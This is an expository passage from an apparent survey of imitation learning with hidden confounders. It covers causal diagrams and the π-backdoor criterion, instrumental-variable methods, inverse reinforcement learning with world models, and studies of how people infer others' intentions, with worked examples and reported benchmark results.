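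The proof has two parts. If the true rule is a program of L bits, the learner's predictions of what the world produces can be worse than the true rule's by at most L × ln 2 in total, however long the interaction lasts. This is because the true program starts with a weight of 2^−L, and every prediction that it makes better than its rivals raises its share. The coin toss then carries the limit over to the learner's own turns. The learner is equally well prepared on both kinds of turn, so its expected errors on them are in the ratio ρ to 1 − ρ. Therefore

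expected total divergence on the learner's turns ≤ ρ / (1 − ρ) × L × ln 2,

where the divergence at each turn compares the learner's probabilities with those of the step the world would have supplied.

If there is always exactly one right step, the same number limits how many wrong steps the learner can expect to take. For a rule of 1,000 bits and a fair coin, the limit is 693 wrong steps, however many turns there are. If the learner has to act nine times out of ten, the limit rises to about 6,200. If the right step is partly random, the guarantee instead limits the number of turns on which the learner's probabilities are far off. With a fair coin, they can be expected to differ from the right ones by more than 0.1 on at most about 35,000 turns.

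### Why this does not solve the recordings-only problem

With a fixed set of recordings, every step comes from the world during training and from the learner afterwards. In Ortega's terms, ρ is 0 and then 1. At ρ = 1 the factor ρ / (1 − ρ) is infinite, so the guarantee no longer holds. The learner could also tell the two phases apart, which would let programs like B survive.

Ortega names two ways the transfer can fail even with turn-taking. One is any cue that reveals whose turn it is. Chat assistants usually have such a cue, because a marker in the text shows where their reply begins. The other is selection, as when the chef demonstrates the easy steps and leaves the hard ones to the learner. Good predictions on the chef's turns then reveal little about the learner's turns.

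The guarantee is also limited, because it only compares the learner with what the world would have done given the same visible history. If the chef smells something that isn't in that history, the chef's reaction counts as random in the comparison. In the game with the prize and the frog, a learner that opened each box half the time would meet the standard perfectly and find a frog in half its games. Ortega adds that the result guarantees neither high reward nor safety.

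No computer can run this learner, because no computer can weigh all programs. Any learner that a computer can run will fail on some computable interaction. Restricting the rules to at most n bits makes success possible in principle, but a learner guaranteed to master all of them must have a description whose length grows at least in proportion to n. The result therefore describes what an ideal learner could do with turn-taking, and is not a method for training a robot. It also leaves open whether the shortest program that fits contains the expert's real reasons.

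### What these methods add to the data

A learner could check some of these additions more fully than others. Recordings can reveal some failures of Vuorio and colleagues' assumptions. A learner can look for gaps in what the experts tried, and split a long recording in half to see whether the world responded differently in the second part. But, as in the game with the prize and the frog, recordings cannot confirm that θ was settled before the expert acted. Exploration provides a real test, because a learner with the wrong model will mispredict its own runs.

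The theorem is a partial counterexample to Ortega's claim that the learner must supply explanations. The learner does use a ψ, but ψ can be a meaningless serial number if the recordings show what follows every action under every θ. The recordings from the icy road do not show this, so a serial number is not enough there and Ortega's claim holds.

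## Using a causal diagram to choose what to copy

The latent-variable methods try to reconstruct θ or a usable substitute for it. Other methods leave θ unknown and give the learner a diagram of what affects what. The learner uses the diagram to decide which inputs it can safely rely on when copying the expert.

### A test for safe inputs

A *causal diagram* has a node for each quantity, including hidden ones, and an arrow from one quantity to another if the first directly affects the second. In the icy road example, arrows go from ice to the driver's speed (by way of the forecast), from ice to skidding, and from speed to skidding.

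A path of arrows can make two quantities statistically related, whichever way the arrows point. Two rules determine whether a path is open:

- A path through a common cause or an intermediate step is open. It closes if the learner takes the value of that quantity into account.
- A path on which two arrows meet at a common effect is closed. It opens if the learner takes the value of that effect into account.

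The second rule is less intuitive. A flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated, but either will stop a car from starting. If a car won't start and its tank is full, the battery is probably flat.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, turned these rules into a test called the *π-backdoor criterion*. First, erase the arrows that leave the action, so that the action's own effects no longer count as a connection. Then look for a set Z of quantities that the learner can observe before it acts, such that no open path connects the action to the outcome once the learner takes Z into account. If there is such a set, the learner should copy how often the expert chose each action given Z,

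π(a) = P(a | Z),

and ignore its other inputs.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the learner's outcomes then have the same distribution as the expert's in every world that fits the diagram. If no set passes, no method for turning recordings into a policy has this guarantee. The recordings don't have to include the outcome, so a learner can match the expert's outcomes without being able to calculate how good they are.

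The icy road fails the test because the path from speed back to ice and on to skidding is open, and the learner sees nothing that would close it. But the learner does not need all of the expert's senses. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drivers who react to car horns, which the recordings leave out. If the horns depend only on the positions of the surrounding cars, and the learner's cameras show them all, those positions close the path and the learner can do as well as the drivers.

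Whether copying is safe also depends on which outcome matters. Suppose a driver's destination affects the steering. If the outcome is avoiding a collision at the next junction, the destination may be connected to it only through the steering, in which case copying is safe. But if the outcome is delivering a parcel to the right address, the destination also affects the outcome directly, so the test fails.

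### Several actions in a row

Kumor and colleagues extend the test to tasks with several actions. Their *sequential π-backdoor criterion* checks each action in turn, starting with the last, and assumes that the learner will take all the later actions using the inputs already chosen for them. An action passes if its inputs close every path to the outcome, as before, or if it no longer affects the outcome once the learner has taken the later actions.

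Under the second option, a later action can make up for an earlier mistake. Suppose a packer picks a provisional box on a tip from her supervisor, then weighs the parcel and picks the final box by weight. If only the final box matters, a learner that imitates her by using the weight to pick the final box can get the provisional box wrong without affecting the result.

An example from Kumor and colleagues shows why the check has to assume that the learner takes the later actions. Two hidden coins each show 0 or 1. The expert's first action is the number on the first coin. A light then shows 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, and the expert's second action repeats the light. The expert succeeds if the two actions and the second coin add up to an even number, which they always do. The learner can imitate each action separately, by choosing 0 or 1 at random and then repeating the light.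 But its random choice is unrelated to the first coin, so it succeeds only half the time, whatever it does next. This problem passes an older sequential test from causal inference but correctly fails the new one.

As with the original criterion, Kumor and colleagues prove that theirs is both necessary and sufficient.

### Why reading the compass makes things worse

Tagor and colleagues apply the sequential test to a simulated ant robot navigating a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing. The learner doesn't, but it has a compass, which the wind disturbs. Neither the expert nor the learner can observe the wind, which also affects how hard it is to reach the goal. θ therefore includes the robot's orientation but not the wind.

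One path in the diagram is

action ← orientation → compass ← wind → outcome.

Two arrows meet at the compass, so the path through it is closed unless the learner uses the reading. The test therefore excludes the compass and keeps the robot's position, joint angles and velocities.

A simplified example from the same paper quantifies the damage. A robot at a junction can take an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, or a sheltered one, which succeeds three quarters of the time in any weather. During the recordings it is windy a quarter of the time, so both routes succeed equally often and the expert has no reason to prefer either. The expert takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two times in three. The compass shows the right direction in calm weather and the opposite direction in wind.

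The compass helps predict which route the expert takes. The expert takes the sheltered route six times in seven when the compass points to it, and the exposed route three times in five when the compass points to that one. A learner that always picks the expert's more likely route will therefore follow the compass. The table gives each policy's chance of success in the recorded weather and when there is wind three quarters of the time.

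| Policy | Recorded weather | Windier weather |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Copies the expert's frequencies, ignoring the compass | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Copies the expert's frequencies for each compass reading | 0.721 | 0.517 |
| Always follows the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |

On a windy day, the robot still faces the sheltered route two times in three, but the compass then points to the exposed route, and a robot that follows it is certain to fail. The other third of the time, it takes the sheltered route and succeeds three times in four, so it succeeds on only ⅓ × ¾ = ¼ of windy days. The expert avoids this because the direction it faces doesn't depend on the wind. By reading the compass, the learner makes its choice depend on the wind, and it usually takes the exposed route when the day is windy.

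In this example, the orientation affects which route the expert chooses but not whether either route succeeds, so it works like a preference. The learner doesn't need to know the orientation, and copying how often the expert takes each route overall is enough.

More recordings would only give a better estimate of the six in seven. Tagor and colleagues also prove that a family of methods designed to cope with changed conditions cannot help. These methods weight some recorded situations more than others. This changes how much each compass reading counts but not what the expert most often did at that reading, so a learner using any of these methods still ends up following the compass.

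### Results as the mazes grow

Tagor and colleagues tested eight learning methods in four simulated mazes, two for the ant and two for a humanoid robot with a vibration sensor that earth tremors disturb. Four methods used every available input, and the other four were the same methods without the misleading sensor. The table shows how often the robots reached the goal, as a percentage.

| Maze | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Plain cloning |
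|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Causal cloning is ordinary behavioural cloning on the approved inputs. It achieved 88.9% of the expert's success rate in the medium ant maze, 71.2% in the large one and 30.8% in the medium humanoid maze. The expert's successful runs in these mazes take about 300, 650 and 1,000 steps, and Tagor and colleagues attribute the decline to compounding error. Choosing the right inputs doesn't help a robot that has drifted into situations the recordings don't cover. An earlier causal method, a version of generative adversarial imitation learning, declined even faster, from 84.6% to 13.1% to zero.

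The new methods are Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for each step in the expert's recordings and 0 for each of the learner's own, then uses reinforcement learning to maximize reward over time. This gives the learner a reason to return to situations the expert visited. IQ-Learn estimates the long-term value of actions in a way consistent with the expert's choices. On average, the new methods reached about 90% of the expert's success rate, while causal cloning reached 74%. These figures appear to compare success rates averaged over all four mazes, so the easier mazes count for more. In the medium humanoid maze alone, the new methods reached 73% and 57%.

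However, the new methods train on up to two million steps of their own experience, while causal cloning never acts during training. Causal cloning's results are therefore the relevant ones for a learner that has only recordings.

The four methods that used every input never reached the goal in either ant maze. They did slightly better in the medium humanoid maze, where plain cloning had the highest success rate of the four, at 5.4%. The large humanoid maze is a weak test of the methods because even the expert rarely succeeded there.

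These failures occur only if the disturbance changes after training. While the wind behaved as it had in the recordings, learners that used the compass did about as well as those that ignored it, and sometimes better, so testing only in those conditions would not have revealed the problem. The disturbance also has to be large. When Tagor and colleagues reduced it to 15% of its full strength, three of the four methods that used the compass succeeded about 80% of the time in the medium ant maze, close to their causal versions. At 50%, two of those three never succeeded. Dropping a sensor gives up some real information, so it is worthwhile only if the sensor's errors are likely to change.

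The mazes also depart from the theory in two ways. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the orientation breaks the condition for exact imitation, so dropping the compass gives only an approximation in the mazes, unlike at the junction. They also had to simplify the sequential test, which took over four hours on a 2,000-step task. The simplified version takes seconds, but it assumes that hidden influences reach back only a few steps and that the same diagram applies throughout. They note that a persistent hidden goal would violate this. A forecast that affects a driver for a whole journey would violate it too.

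### Using an earlier observation to cancel the noise

Instrumental-variable methods, such as the one Shao and colleagues applied to airline prices, don't need a full diagram. They can use an earlier observation to isolate the expert's real response.

Suppose a pilot always tries to correct a drone's full deviation from its route, so the intended correction is −s when the deviation is s. A gust that the pilot cannot see adds the same amount, u, to both the deviation and the recorded correction. The deviation also depends on an earlier one, z, so that

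s = z + u and a = −s + u.

If z and u are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, the four combinations give deviations of 2, 0, 0 and −2, with recorded corrections of −1, −1, 1 and 1. A clone learns the average correction at each deviation, which is −1 at 2, 0 at 0 and 1 at −2. This is half the correction the pilot intended.

If we sort the same data by z, the average deviation is 1 and the average correction is −1 when z is 1, and both signs reverse when z is −1. The gusts cancel out within each group, which leaves the pilot's rule of correcting the full deviation.

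This works only if z is related to the current deviation, is unrelated to the current gust, and affects the correction only through the current situation. If the gust had already been blowing when the drone was at z, the second condition would fail and the answer would be wrong again.

In Shao and colleagues' method, the history up to k steps ago plays the part of z. Besides additive noise, the method assumes that somebody knows k, or at least an upper limit for it. Shao and colleagues say that k generally cannot be verified from data, and that the method is unsuitable for much of healthcare, where hidden influences rarely just add up. They prove that

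lost reward ≤ T² × (cεν + 2δ),

where T is the number of steps, ε is the error in the fit, ν is larger for a weaker instrument, and c depends on the noise. The last term, δ, measures how much of the expert's hidden knowledge the history leaves undetermined. Even a perfect fit does not reduce that term.

The simulations show the same limit. In a ticket-pricing task with 40 recordings of 500 steps each, clones with and without access to the history scored close to what a random policy scores. The new method came closest to the expert when k was 1. By k = 20, it did little better than a method that removes the noise but does not account for what the expert knew, because a history that ends 20 steps ago contains little information about the current season.

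Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, try to find the right delay from the recordings. They first show that methods built for noise affecting two consecutive actions do much worse when the noise affects three. Their method takes an earlier situation as a candidate instrument, uses it to fit a rule for the expert's actions, and subtracts the rule's predictions from the recorded actions. The candidate passes if the remainder is statistically independent of it.

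The fitting step already removes any average relationship between the remainder and the candidate, so a bad candidate can be detected only through other patterns, such as the remainder varying more for some values of the candidate than for others. In a linear system where all the noise follows a bell curve, these patterns don't appear, so every candidate passes. The method therefore needs some noise that doesn't follow a bell curve or, in nonlinear systems, a related technical condition. It also assumes that noise is added to the action and affects it in the same way throughout.

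In three simulated control tasks, the test eventually picked a valid instrument more than 80% of the time. Policies trained with these instruments did better than earlier methods, including in a fully offline version. But they also did better when there was no hidden noise, especially with few recordings, so removing the noise cannot explain the whole improvement.

In Zeng and colleagues' model, the expert reacts only to the recorded situation. The hidden causes are disturbances such as fatigue or a phone call, so the method corrects the record of behaviour for them but does not address what the expert knew or wanted.

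### Where the diagram would come from

The researchers who built the mazes knew the correct diagram because they had written the simulator. Engineers may also know much of the diagram for a real robot. For example, they can be confident that a compass reading does not push the robot. A diagram for a person at work is much harder to draw, because the person's reasons may include things nobody thought to list.

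The recordings alone do not always determine the result of the test. Zhang and colleagues compare two diagrams for the driver who reacts to an unrecorded tail light. The light also affects the outcome directly in the first diagram but not in the second. Neither the light nor the outcome is in the data, so both diagrams fit any set of recordings equally well, but only the second passes the test.

Tagor and colleagues list this dependence on a known diagram as a limitation. If the diagram lacks an arrow from a confounder to the action, the wrong inputs can pass the test. The paper describes learning the diagram from data, before or during training, as an open problem.

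Drawing a diagram still requires less knowledge than explaining the expert's behaviour. The person drawing it has to know which things a hidden reason could affect, but not what the reason was, how strong its effects are or how many reasons there might be. This is further evidence against the stronger reading of Ortega's claim, that the learner must invent a stand-in for the expert's reasons. The weaker reading is not affected, because the arrows come from outside the data.

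### When no set of inputs passes

The test fails if the car in the horn example loses its side cameras. In Kumor and colleagues' version, the drivers always succeed, while the learner succeeds half the time under any policy. This is because the missing side view determines the right action, and the car's other observations are unrelated to that view.

Imitation is sometimes still possible when the diagram fails the test. Failure means that the learner has no guarantee covering every world that fits the diagram, but the recorded data may rule out the worst of those worlds. Zhang and colleagues describe a way to use the data when the recordings include a *surrogate*, a quantity that carries all of the action's influence on the outcome. If the learner can calculate how each policy would change the surrogate, it can match the expert's outcomes by picking a policy that gives the surrogate the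 same distribution as in the recordings.

In one example, a hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome, and the diagram alone does not identify a safe policy. With the probabilities in this example, the expert succeeds 82% of the time. A learner can work out from the data that always taking the same action would also succeed 82% of the time, though not necessarily on the same occasions as the expert.

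This would not help the car on the icy road, even if the recordings included a measurement of wheel slip. Ice affects slip directly as well as through the driver's choice of speed. No recorded driver went fast on ice, so the learner cannot calculate how much its wheels would slip if it drove fast there. To close the path, it would need a sensor for whatever cue the drivers use to detect ice, and new recordings that include the sensor's readings.

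## Inferring a reward from recorded choices

A causal diagram can show which inputs are safe to rely on, but not what the expert was trying to do. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer that goal from the expert's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a *reward function*, a numerical statement of what an agent is trying to achieve, and looks for behaviour that scores highly. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that makes it reasonable. This reward then serves as the supplied explanation, ψ. It gives a reason for the action, whereas ψ in a latent-variable policy can be just a label.

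### From choices to a reward

People don't always take the best option, even by their own standards. Most methods therefore assume that experts are *noisily rational*, which means that they choose better options more often. The standard formula is

P(option i) = exp(Rᵢ) / Σ exp(Rⱼ),

where Rᵢ is the total reward of option i and the sum runs over everything the expert could have done. Researchers call this the maximum-entropy model, because it is the most random way of choosing that still earns a given average reward.

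Suppose a delivery firm's drivers can reach the harbour in 20 minutes by the ring road or 30 through the town, and 80 of 100 recorded trips use the ring road. Suppose also that the drivers care only about time, so the reward for a trip is R = −w × minutes, where w is how much each minute lowers the reward. The learner tries different values of w and keeps the one that makes the recorded trips most probable.

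| w | Predicted share on the ring road | Log-probability of the 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −69.3 |
| 0.139 | 80% | −50.0 |
| 0.3 | 95% | −64.9 |

The best value is ln(80/20) / 10 ≈ 0.139. With this reward, every five minutes saved doubles the odds that a driver picks a route.

Most tasks involve many choices in a row, and an action matters partly because of where it leads. The formula then uses the long-term value Q of each action in place of R:

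π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)  
Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[ln Σ exp Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, E is the average over possible next situations s′, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Economists and machine learning researchers use this same model under different names (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*). In the economists' version, a driver always picks the best route, but on each trip has reasons for or against each one that the observer can't see. In the machine learning version, the driver gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Kang proves that the two versions produce identical recordings.

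The economists' version allows for hidden intentions only if the private reasons behind a choice are new at every step, unrelated to earlier ones, and have no effect on what happens next. A forecast of ice doesn't meet these conditions, because it can influence a driver for a whole journey and the ice affects whether the car skids.

### What a reward adds to a policy

Suppose roadworks add 15 minutes to the ring road. A clone whose inputs or training data don't include roadworks still takes the ring road 80% of the time. A learner with the reward compares 35 minutes on the ring road with 30 on the other route, and takes the ring road one time in three. If the firm switches to a slow van that takes 30 minutes by either route, the learner splits its trips evenly.

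The reward also covers actions that nobody took in the recordings. If a new bridge cuts the journey to 15 minutes, the three routes have weights of 8, 4 and 1, so the learner takes the bridge on 62% of trips, the ring road on 31% and the town road on 8%. A clone has no recorded trips over the bridge to copy. The learner can also do better than the drivers by dropping the noise and always taking the quickest route.

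All these predictions depend on the assumption that only time matters. Drivers who chose the ring road to avoid traffic lights would have produced the same 100 recordings, but they might put up with the roadworks. More varied recordings can help distinguish such motives. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that a reward can carry over to new conditions if the demonstrations come from environments that respond differently enough to the same actions. Its method chooses the environment for the expert's next demonstration, so the expert must still be available. *ConTraIRL* (2026) tests rewards on new combinations of goals and conditions, but needs a few labelled expert states from each new combination.

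### What the recordings leave out

The learner needed the town route's travel time, 30 minutes, to find w. If every driver had taken the ring road, the recordings would not have included that figure. The formula sums over all the options, so a learner can't score a reward without information about what the other actions would have led to.

A learner that ignores the alternatives can get the purpose badly wrong. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, give the example of someone who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding. A learner that only counted hours would infer that this person likes flights twice as much as weddings. But someone who only wanted to fly could have taken thousands of other flights, few of which lead to this wedding. The sum in the formula accounts for this because it is large for any purpose that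 many other trips would have served equally well.

A learner that can act can try the alternatives to see what happens. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) reports 96 experiments in which real robots trained from scratch this way, learning a reward and a model of their surroundings together. An offline learner has to predict the consequences instead. One way is to train a *world model*, a network that predicts the next situation from the current situation and action, and test policies in that model.

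The danger is that the policy will exploit the model's mistakes. As the survey *World Models* (2026) explains, prediction errors can build up quickly once a simulated run leaves the recorded data, and a policy may then find highly rewarded paths that exist only in the model. The usual remedy is to make the learner pessimistic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as

adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a),

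where u is the model's uncertainty about what follows action a in situation s, and λ sets how much that uncertainty counts.

### A world model with a penalty

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, apply this remedy to reward inference. Their method uses expert demonstrations together with a larger collection of transitions, which record what followed an action and need not come from an expert. It works as follows:

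1. Train several networks on the transitions to predict the next situation.
2. Set a penalty for each situation and action according to how uncertain the networks are.
3. Using the current guess at the reward, improve a policy inside the world model, with the penalty included.
4. Compare an expert's run with a simulated run of that policy. Raise the reward for what the expert did and lower it for what the policy did.
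5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward settles.

Zeng and colleagues prove that the world model only needs a low average error in the situations the expert visits, for the actions the expert takes there. The effect of this error on the fit is at most proportional to γ / (1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99, so even small errors can matter in long tasks.

However, the guarantee covers only how well the inferred reward explains the expert's recorded actions, which a good clone also reproduces. It does not show that the reward is right in situations the expert never visited, and those situations are the main reason to infer a reward.

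The penalty could even make the reward worse there. Suppose an expert picks action A over action B 90% of the time, and B carries a penalty of 2 because the data contain few examples of it. The reward and the penalty together have to account for a difference of ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so the reward is only 0.2 higher for A than for B. If someone later uses this reward where B is familiar and carries no penalty, the learner will pick A only 55% of the time.

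Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots. The table compares world models that were each trained on one of three datasets: transitions from a half-trained policy, transitions from that policy's earlier training, or a mixture that included expert runs.

| Robot | Half-trained policy | Earlier practice | Mixture with expert runs | Plain cloning | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
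| Hopper | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,512 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 4,472 | 12,175 |
| Walker2d | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 2,329 | 5,384 |

The method did best when the transitions covered what the expert does, as the theory predicts. With the half-trained policy's data, it did worse than cloning on Hopper. Zeng and colleagues also used a reward inferred with one set of transitions to label another set, then trained a new policy on the labelled data. This policy did about as well as one trained with a reward inferred directly from the second set. But the robots and their physics were the same in both sets, so the experiment did not test the reward under changed conditions.

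The penalty would not help on the icy road, because it measures a shortage of data and the recordings contain plenty of fast passes over that stretch, all on dry days. The networks would all predict that driving fast there is safe, so the penalty would be close to zero. The learner would then have to attribute the slowing to taste, inferring that drivers like going fast there only enough to do it four times in five. A clone that copies those frequencies skids on 8% of its trips, and a learner that drops the noise and always takes the action with the higher reward skids on 10%.

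### Doing without the world model

Later offline methods have tried to avoid simulation. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) takes situations from the demonstrations, lets the current policy choose actions there, and trains a network to estimate the rewards that would follow. The network still has to estimate rewards for actions that nobody took, but it generalises from the recorded ones instead of simulating where each would lead. The method also infers a range of possible rewards for each action rather than a single number, because an expert might avoid an action that is good on average but occasionally disastrous.

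In one test, Wu and colleagues used simulated robots that risked a large penalty for moving too fast or tipping too far. For example, HalfCheetah had a 10% chance of losing 70 points whenever it exceeded a speed limit. The experts were cautious and scored 3,540 on average. From ten demonstrations, the new method scored 3,469. Plain cloning, which uses no world model, scored 2,828, and Zeng and colleagues' method scored only 826. Wu and colleagues attribute that low score to the method's world model, which was trained on data from robots that ignored the risk and so didn't match what the cautious experts did.

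On the ordinary version of HalfCheetah, Zeng and colleagues' world model scored 11,231 and Wu and colleagues' method scored 7,779, but the world model had more data. Wu and colleagues report that their method reaches 11,239 with the same amount. On the other two robots, their method scored slightly higher than the world model even with less data.

They also compared inferred rewards with something other than behaviour, which few studies do. Their data came from mice that explored an arena while researchers recorded dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. The method used only the behaviour, but the average rewards it inferred had a correlation of about 0.3 with the dopamine signal. The correlation is modest, but it suggests that the inferred rewards reflect something real in the animal.

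*BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) also replaces the world model, using pessimistic estimates of the long-term value of each action. Training lowers these estimates for actions that are rare in the data, and the method then infers the reward that would produce them. With a single demonstration, it beat the methods it was compared with on three of four simulated robots. This is weaker evidence for offline learning, because Park tested the inferred rewards by letting a robot practise with them in the simulator. Park also did not test Zeng and colleagues' method.

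### How people infer a purpose

People seem to make similar inferences when they watch each other. Psychologists describe this as *inverse planning*: an observer imagines how a sensible person would pursue each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which goal best explains what the person did,

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal).

In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people animations of a figure moving around a simple maze with three possible goals, and asked them to rate how likely each goal was at various points along the path. In some mazes a wall blocked the direct route, and in others the wall had a gap. The researchers compared the ratings with the predictions of several models built on a noisily rational planner. The best model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings at above 0.9. To match people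 well, a model had to allow for the figure changing its goal or having a goal along the way.

The gap matters because it gives the figure a shorter route to goal A. Suppose that each step has a reward of −1, that the direct route to A takes four steps and a detour takes six, and that the detour is the obvious way to goal B. If the wall is solid, the detour is also the only way to A, so taking it is not evidence for either goal. If the wall has a gap, a figure heading for A would take the detour with probability exp(−6) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)) ≈ 0.12. Seeing the detour then lowers the probability of A from 50% to 11%.

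The experiment measured how people attribute goals, not whether their attributions are correct. The figure in these mazes also knew the layout as well as the participants did, so they had to work out what it wanted, but never anything it knew that they didn't.

Even young children can do more than copy the movements they see. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), Meltzoff had an adult try and fail to perform simple acts with toys in front of 18-month-old infants. For instance, the adult pulled at the ends of a toy dumbbell but let a hand slip off, so the dumbbell never came apart. Given the toys, the infants completed the acts about as often as infants who had seen the adult succeed, and much more often than infants who had seen neither. In a second experiment, a mechanical device made similar movements with the dumbbell, and infants who watched it were far less likely to pull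 the toy apart than infants who watched a person.

A policy cloned from the failed attempts would have let its hand slip. The infants could do better because they had guessed the purpose and knew from experience how to pull things. The slipping hand may also have drawn their attention to the parts of the toy that come apart, which could explain some of the effect without any understanding of intention.

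### Intent as a program

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) expresses an intention as a short Python program, for example one that means "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". Given a new scene, the program finds the relevant objects and lists the goals, their order, and any constraints. A planning system then works out how to move the robot's arm. A reward function for a kitchen task would have to score every arrangement of every object, and a fixed list of goals would leave out most tasks.

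To find the program, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, looks at one to three demonstrations and proposes several candidates. The planner scores them, the model revises its proposals in light of the scores, and the cycle repeats. The score depends on three things:

- **Fit.** The demonstration has to satisfy the program's goals and constraints.
- **Choice of plan.** The planner generates other ways to reach the same goals and checks whether the demonstrated one was sensible by comparison. A detour therefore counts as evidence for an extra goal only if a shorter way was available.
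- **Specificity.** A program gains support if the demonstration would be a coincidence without it. Suppose only one in twenty easy ways of putting a mug on a coaster keeps the mug upright throughout. If the demonstrator kept it upright, the odds that this was intended rise by a factor of 20.

To compare plans, the system samples many ways of carrying out each one and computes

plan cost = −(1/β) × ln(average of exp(−β × cost of each attempt)),

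where β sets how strongly the demonstrator prefers cheap options, and a failed attempt adds zero to the average. With β = 1, a plan that costs 1 but works only one time in ten has a plan cost of 3.3. A plan that always works at a cost of 2 has a plan cost of 2, so the model expects people to prefer it.

Zandonati and colleagues first tested the system on 35 simulated tasks that involved moving coloured shapes around a table. On the 25 spatial tasks, it succeeded in new scenes 59% of the time after three demonstrations. A version without the planner's scores, in which the language model checked its own proposals, succeeded 22% of the time. On the ten harder tasks, which had rules such as "if there is a triangle, move the circles", the full system succeeded 24% of the time and the other version 14%. People who watched the demonstrations also made many mistakes. They identified the task more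 often than the system's first choice did, and about as often as the system's top five programs included the right one.

On a real robot arm, the system found the right program for three of four long tidying tasks from a single demonstration. The resulting plans were correct in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, the figure after three demonstrations was 10%. These figures don't account for errors in carrying out the plans, when the arm sometimes missed or dropped objects.

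The system needs so few demonstrations because most of its knowledge comes from the language model, which suggests what people usually want, and the planner, which already encodes the results of picking up, moving and placing objects. This solves the problem of unseen alternatives for tasks that the planner covers, but neither source would show what a demonstrator had been told. If a supervisor had asked the packer to set one batch aside, the system would try to explain the choice by a visible feature of the batch, and might infer a preference about colour when colour had nothing to do with the request.

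### Several intentions in one recording

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, developed PRISM, which infers a separate reward for each intention. Like IDIL, it allows the goal to change during a recording and needs the number of intentions in advance. A small network with a memory estimates from the recording how likely each intention is at each step. PRISM then combines this estimate with the probability of the recorded action under each intention. If the network gives "water" and "home" a probability of 0.5 each, and the recorded action has a probability of 0.6 under "water" and 0.2 under "home", the probability of "water" becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%.

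These probabilities determine how much each step counts towards each reward. PRISM calculates the rewards, updates the network and repeats. This requires a table of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another, which must be either provided or estimated from the recordings.

The memory lets PRISM handle switches that depend on what has built up over time. In a simulated grid, the expert became more likely to give up on its goal each time it hit a barrier, and PRISM's estimates tracked this hidden frustration. Sheng and colleagues then applied PRISM to recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored a maze in the dark for seven hours. With three intentions, PRISM produced one reward map that led to the water, one that led back to the entrance, and one with no clear destination, which the researchers named exploration. Switches between intentions coincided with the mice's visits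 to the water and the entrance. PRISM also fitted held-out recordings better than an earlier method that allows goals to change, with an average log-likelihood of −0.65 compared with −0.73.

The third dataset contained demonstrations by people operating a robot arm. PRISM needs a limited set of situations and actions, so Sheng and colleagues sorted the camera images into 2,048 groups and the movements into 32. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. These are phases of a movement and don't explain why anyone wanted the object moved.

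The fit does not show how many intentions there are. On the robot data, the log-likelihood kept improving as intentions were added, from −2.52 with one to −1.17 with four and −0.82 with six. Sheng and colleagues chose four because the segments became too short to interpret beyond that. Part of the improvement may also come from the network's input, which in the mouse and robot experiments includes the action taken at the current step. The network can therefore select the intention that best fits an action it has already received. A good score does not necessarily mean that the model can predict what the mouse or the operator will do next.

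### Practising first

Wantlin and colleagues reverse the usual order by training the learner before it sees any demonstrations. The learner first teaches itself to reach as many situations as it can. It picks a situation it has rarely visited, tries to get there, and trains on the result. Because the learner chose the goal, it can label each practice run with that goal. It uses the labeled runs to train a second network to infer the goal from the situations and actions. When the learner later sees a demonstration, it infers the expert's goal and tries to reach it, with no further training.

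This also handles the case of the flight and the wedding. During practice, the learner passes through some situations on the way to many different goals, so it learns that those situations are weak evidence of where a run is heading. Wantlin and colleagues prove that, once the practising policy is optimal, this training gives the right probabilities for the expert's goal. The proof assumes that experts are noisily rational and that each is trying to reach a particular situation.

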